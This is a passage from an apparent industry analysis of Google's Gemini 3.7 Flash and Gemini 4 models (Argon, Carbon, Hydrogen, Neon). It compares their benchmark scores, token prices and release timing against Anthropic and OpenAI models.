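Google had not released a new flagship, but 3.7 Flash was already a better model for programmers than the old one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored far higher on DeepSWE, gave more consistent answers in spreadsheet analysis, and cost less than half as much per token during the introductory period.

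The harder comparison is with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models Google's rivals sold in August. The table shows test results that Google, Artificial Analysis and others published in August and September.

| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 65.3% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.8% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
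| GDP.pdf (expert questions about documents) | 34.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 (financial analysis) | 59.0% | 58.6% | not given |
| AA-AnalystAgent (right five times out of five) | 60% | 54% | not given |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 62.7% | not given | 51.2% |
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

3.7 Flash led in business workflows, was at least level with Opus 5 in financial analysis and spreadsheet work, and was somewhat behind in coding. For a company with a steady supply of well-defined jobs, paying less than a fifth as much per token can easily make up for a score a few points lower.

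Flash fell much further behind on long, varied work with little guidance. Google published no Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for 3.7 Flash, but even the stronger 3.8 Flash scored only about half as high as Sol and trailed Opus 5 by more. 3.7 Flash also trailed models cheaper than Sol and Opus 5 in tests of finished reports and presentations. Customers would have wanted 3.5 Pro for these jobs.

A customer could partly make up for the missing flagship by trying Flash first and sending only its failures to an expensive model. On DeepSWE, 3.8 Flash failed about 26% of the time. At Shao's reported costs, using Opus 5 only after a failure would average about $5.44 per task ($2.36 + 0.26 × $11.84), less than half the price of using Opus throughout. This works only if the customer has tests good enough to catch the failures, and it still requires buying a flagship model from another company.

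In early September, 3.8 Flash was Google's highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index but ranked only tenth, according to Shao. 3.7 Flash had scored three points lower. Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had just overtaken every Google model on the index, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X.

### What became of 3.5 Pro

On September 30, Google announced a flagship with a different name. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defense that would be "rolling out soon". On October 13, Google released it to developers and businesses worldwide, 105 days after Pichai's end-of-June deadline for 3.5 Pro. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) called it Google's flagship, released "after months of delays".

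Coverage of the autumn launches mentions neither a release nor a formal cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro, so Google probably dropped it quietly. Axios had written on August 13 that Google might scrap 3.5 Pro and make "Gemini 4 Pro" its next large release, and it was right about everything but the name. By then, Google's leaders had already shifted their attention to Gemini 4, whose progress Hassabis praised in the August 5 note to staff.

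Argon was probably not 3.5 Pro under a new name. In July, Google said 3.5 Pro was in testing while Gemini 4 was still in pre-training, so they were different models then. But Google announced Argon only 71 days later, a short time to finish pre-training, teach a model to act as an agent and test its safety. Either pre-training was nearly complete in July or Google saved time by reusing data and methods from earlier models. Argon may therefore use some of the work done on 3.5 Pro.

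### The Gemini 4 models

Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. It named them after chemical elements, but neither the elements' weights nor their alphabetical order indicates which model is the strongest.

| Model | General release | Price per million tokens from December 1 (input / output) | Place in the line-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | October 13 | $4 / $20 | First Gemini 4 flagship, replaced by Carbon in the API from December 15 |
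| Carbon | November 10 | $4 / $20 | Google's strongest model |
| Hydrogen | November 12 | $1.50 / $7.50 | Fast everyday model, successor to Flash |
| Neon | November 18 | $3 / $15 | Between Hydrogen and Carbon |

Argon started at $2 for input and $10 for output, close to the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both prices doubled after November 30. Subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode. Google said teams using Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written with agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. It is unclear how much of this was due to the model, since teams that adopt a new model early may differ from the rest.

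Google announced Carbon on October 28, just 15 days after Argon's release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it "our strongest model". Google held it back at first while the American government and selected cyber defenders tested it and Google refined its safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). The defenders used it through Fairwind, a program that gives approved organizations Google's models for security work. In November, the only consumers with access to Carbon were Ultra subscribers, who pay $99.99 a month or more.

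Rojas describes Hydrogen as the "workhorse tier" beneath Carbon and Argon. Google claims Hydrogen is 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). It has a fourth thinking level, "xhigh", above the three that 3.7 Flash offered.

Neon has the same four levels. Google reported that Neon came first on AutomationBench with 56.3%, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). 3.7 Flash had scored 30.4% in August. Neon's price per token is four times what 3.7 Flash costs until the end of the year. At xhigh, Neon takes about 57 seconds to produce its first token, according to Voss's *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (2026). 3.7 Flash took about 10 seconds at its highest level.

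Google said that Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at the default thinking level, but that figure depends on which Carbon price it used. Neon's tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's at launch and 25% less from December 1. If Google used Carbon's full price, which applies from December 1, Neon needs about 9% fewer tokens per task (0.68 / 0.75 ≈ 0.91). A customer who switched from Carbon to Neon in November would then have paid about 36% more per task until the end of the month (0.91 × 1.5 ≈ 1.36).

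### Google against Anthropic and OpenAI

Gemini 4 Carbon briefly put Google back in first place. In October it scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Levytam, 2026, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*). But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, one day before most customers could use Carbon, and Fable took the lead. Carbon still cost a quarter as much per token as Fable (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). From December it costs half as much as Fable.

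Later in November, Neon scored 61 at xhigh and ranked third on the same index, where Fable 5.2 scored 65. Carbon had scored 59 in October, but Artificial Analysis revises its index often, so Neon's higher score doesn't prove that it is the better model. Neon also led the firm's Coding Agent Index with 58.6, although the company's previous flagship had reportedly failed because of its coding.

In Google's own tests, Neon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the benchmarks Google listed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each sell a stronger model, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra respectively. In early December, Google was again competing near the top and leading on some kinds of agent work, at prices well below those of Anthropic's best model, but it had not regained the overall lead that Carbon held for less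 than two weeks.
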